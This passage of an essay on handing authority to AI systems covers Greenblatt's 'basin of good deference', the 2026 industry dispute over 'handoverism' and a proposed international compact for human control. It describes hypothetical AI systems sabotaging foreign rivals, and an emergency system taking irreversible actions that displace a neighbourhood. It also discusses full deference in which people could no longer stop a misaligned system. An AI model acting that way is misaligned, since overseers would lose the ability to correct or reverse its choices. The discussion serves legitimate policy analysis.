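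His main hope is a "Basin of Good Deference". The first systems need not be perfectly aligned or wise if they are good enough to improve their successors, which then improve the next generation. A toy calculation shows how a basin differs from ordinary progress. Suppose each generation has a score for its flaws, and the next generation's score is the square of that score divided by 10.

| Generation | Flaws, good start | Flaws, slightly worse start |
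|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 43.0 |

Flaws shrink from any start below 10, which is inside the basin, but from any start above 10 each generation passes on more flaws than it inherited. If developers' tests could be off by 3 points either way, a measured score of 10 could mean a true score anywhere from 7 to 13. The developers would have to decide whether to hand over without knowing whether they were starting inside the basin.

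Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it would be to reach. He also worries that keeping AI systems trustworthy could take far more effort than making them capable. He guesses that if the systems start well, they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over outside dangers.

Judged by the conditions above, the plan does well on reserved questions and tries to keep people able to correct the systems. It is weakest on track record, because the most important work is open-ended and hard to check, and no society has handed over its own future before. Independence would also be difficult, since each generation of advisers would build the next.

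### Can people make the reserved decisions?

Letting people keep the decisions about values helps only if they can still make them, and the speed of AI work makes this difficult. Greenblatt suggests that the first systems might run more than 30 times faster than humans, so each copy would do at least two and a half years' worth of human work in a month. People would then have to choose among the resulting possibilities after following the work for just a month.

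People wouldn't need to understand all that work. A resident can choose between flood plans without knowing hydrology, provided she learns the consequences that could change her mind. People would likewise have to learn such consequences, which here would concern whole forms of government. If they relied entirely on the same systems to tell them what each future would be like, and then approved the one that sounded best, they would hold the reserved power in the same way as Kokotajlo's child king.

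Delay helps more here than in most of the town's decisions, because nobody has to decide soon how to use distant galaxies. If the AI systems really could remove the immediate dangers and keep the options open, people could spend decades working out the values, with better teaching and tools than exist now.

However, managing risk can close some of the options. Greenblatt mentions that the systems might gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, and by advocating for policies. They might also have to stay ahead of rivals in industry and military strength. People disagree about all of these because their values differ, and if one country's AI has already sabotaged another's, deliberation does not start from a neutral position.

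Suppose the flooded town gives its system emergency powers for one winter but leaves the choice of plan to the council. During a storm the system saves the centre by letting water into the old neighbourhood. Everyone survives, but half the families have rented homes elsewhere by spring and don't come back. The council can still choose among Plans A to D, but much less of the neighbourhood is left to keep together.

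The town could limit this by requiring the system to prefer measures that people can undo, and to report which plans each measure would make harder. Residents could also name in advance a few things the system may not sacrifice, even in an emergency. These rules would sometimes lead to deaths or financial losses, so residents would have to choose them knowing this, much as Heidari and Mohseni want democratic agreement before anyone uses their urgent-need track.

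### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 AI company leaders began to argue publicly about such handovers. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles Raz's. They think refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. They compare it with self-driving cars, which people should use if statistics show they are safer.

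Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

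Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, calls the expectation that machines will take over the running of society a "silent consensus" in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay he presents as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence.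 If that is the reason, these people accept AI rule as Hume's passenger accepts the captain, because they see no alternative.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, but Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that he said society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished governing, which he doesn't want AI to do, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) adds that he compared rule by AI with autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient.

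Amodei's distinction fits easy cases. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, can check its safety record and can take a different car next time. The distinction is less clear for a task like "design the town's flood defences from start to finish", because whoever completes it also decides how much a neighbourhood is worth unless residents have decided first. The same would be true of an AI system that distributed resources, even if it derived its rule from human values.

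Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public.

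Mowshowitz thinks that every alternative the companies have suggested is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Boaz Barak, for example, would use aligned AI systems to monitor and restrain misaligned ones while people stay in charge. Mowshowitz points out that this would need a cap on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Amodei similarly accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. His criticism applies to some extent to all the companies, since each sells systems that do more and more work without supervision.

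Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took the firmest position, saying on 30 November that nations should agree on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. Under the proposal, AI would do what people want, and people would be able to tell when it was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. The public would be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

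These guardrails cover much of what makes deference legitimate, especially outside checks and the ability to take authority back. They would rule out Greenblatt's full deference, in which people could no longer stop a misaligned system, but not a more limited arrangement for pumps or medicines. They don't yet list the decisions people must make themselves. A government could keep the power to step in and still approve every recommendation its systems made, because it had no idea what else to want. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, so the negotiators could add such a list and require that the public hear the main alternatives before anyone makes those decisions.
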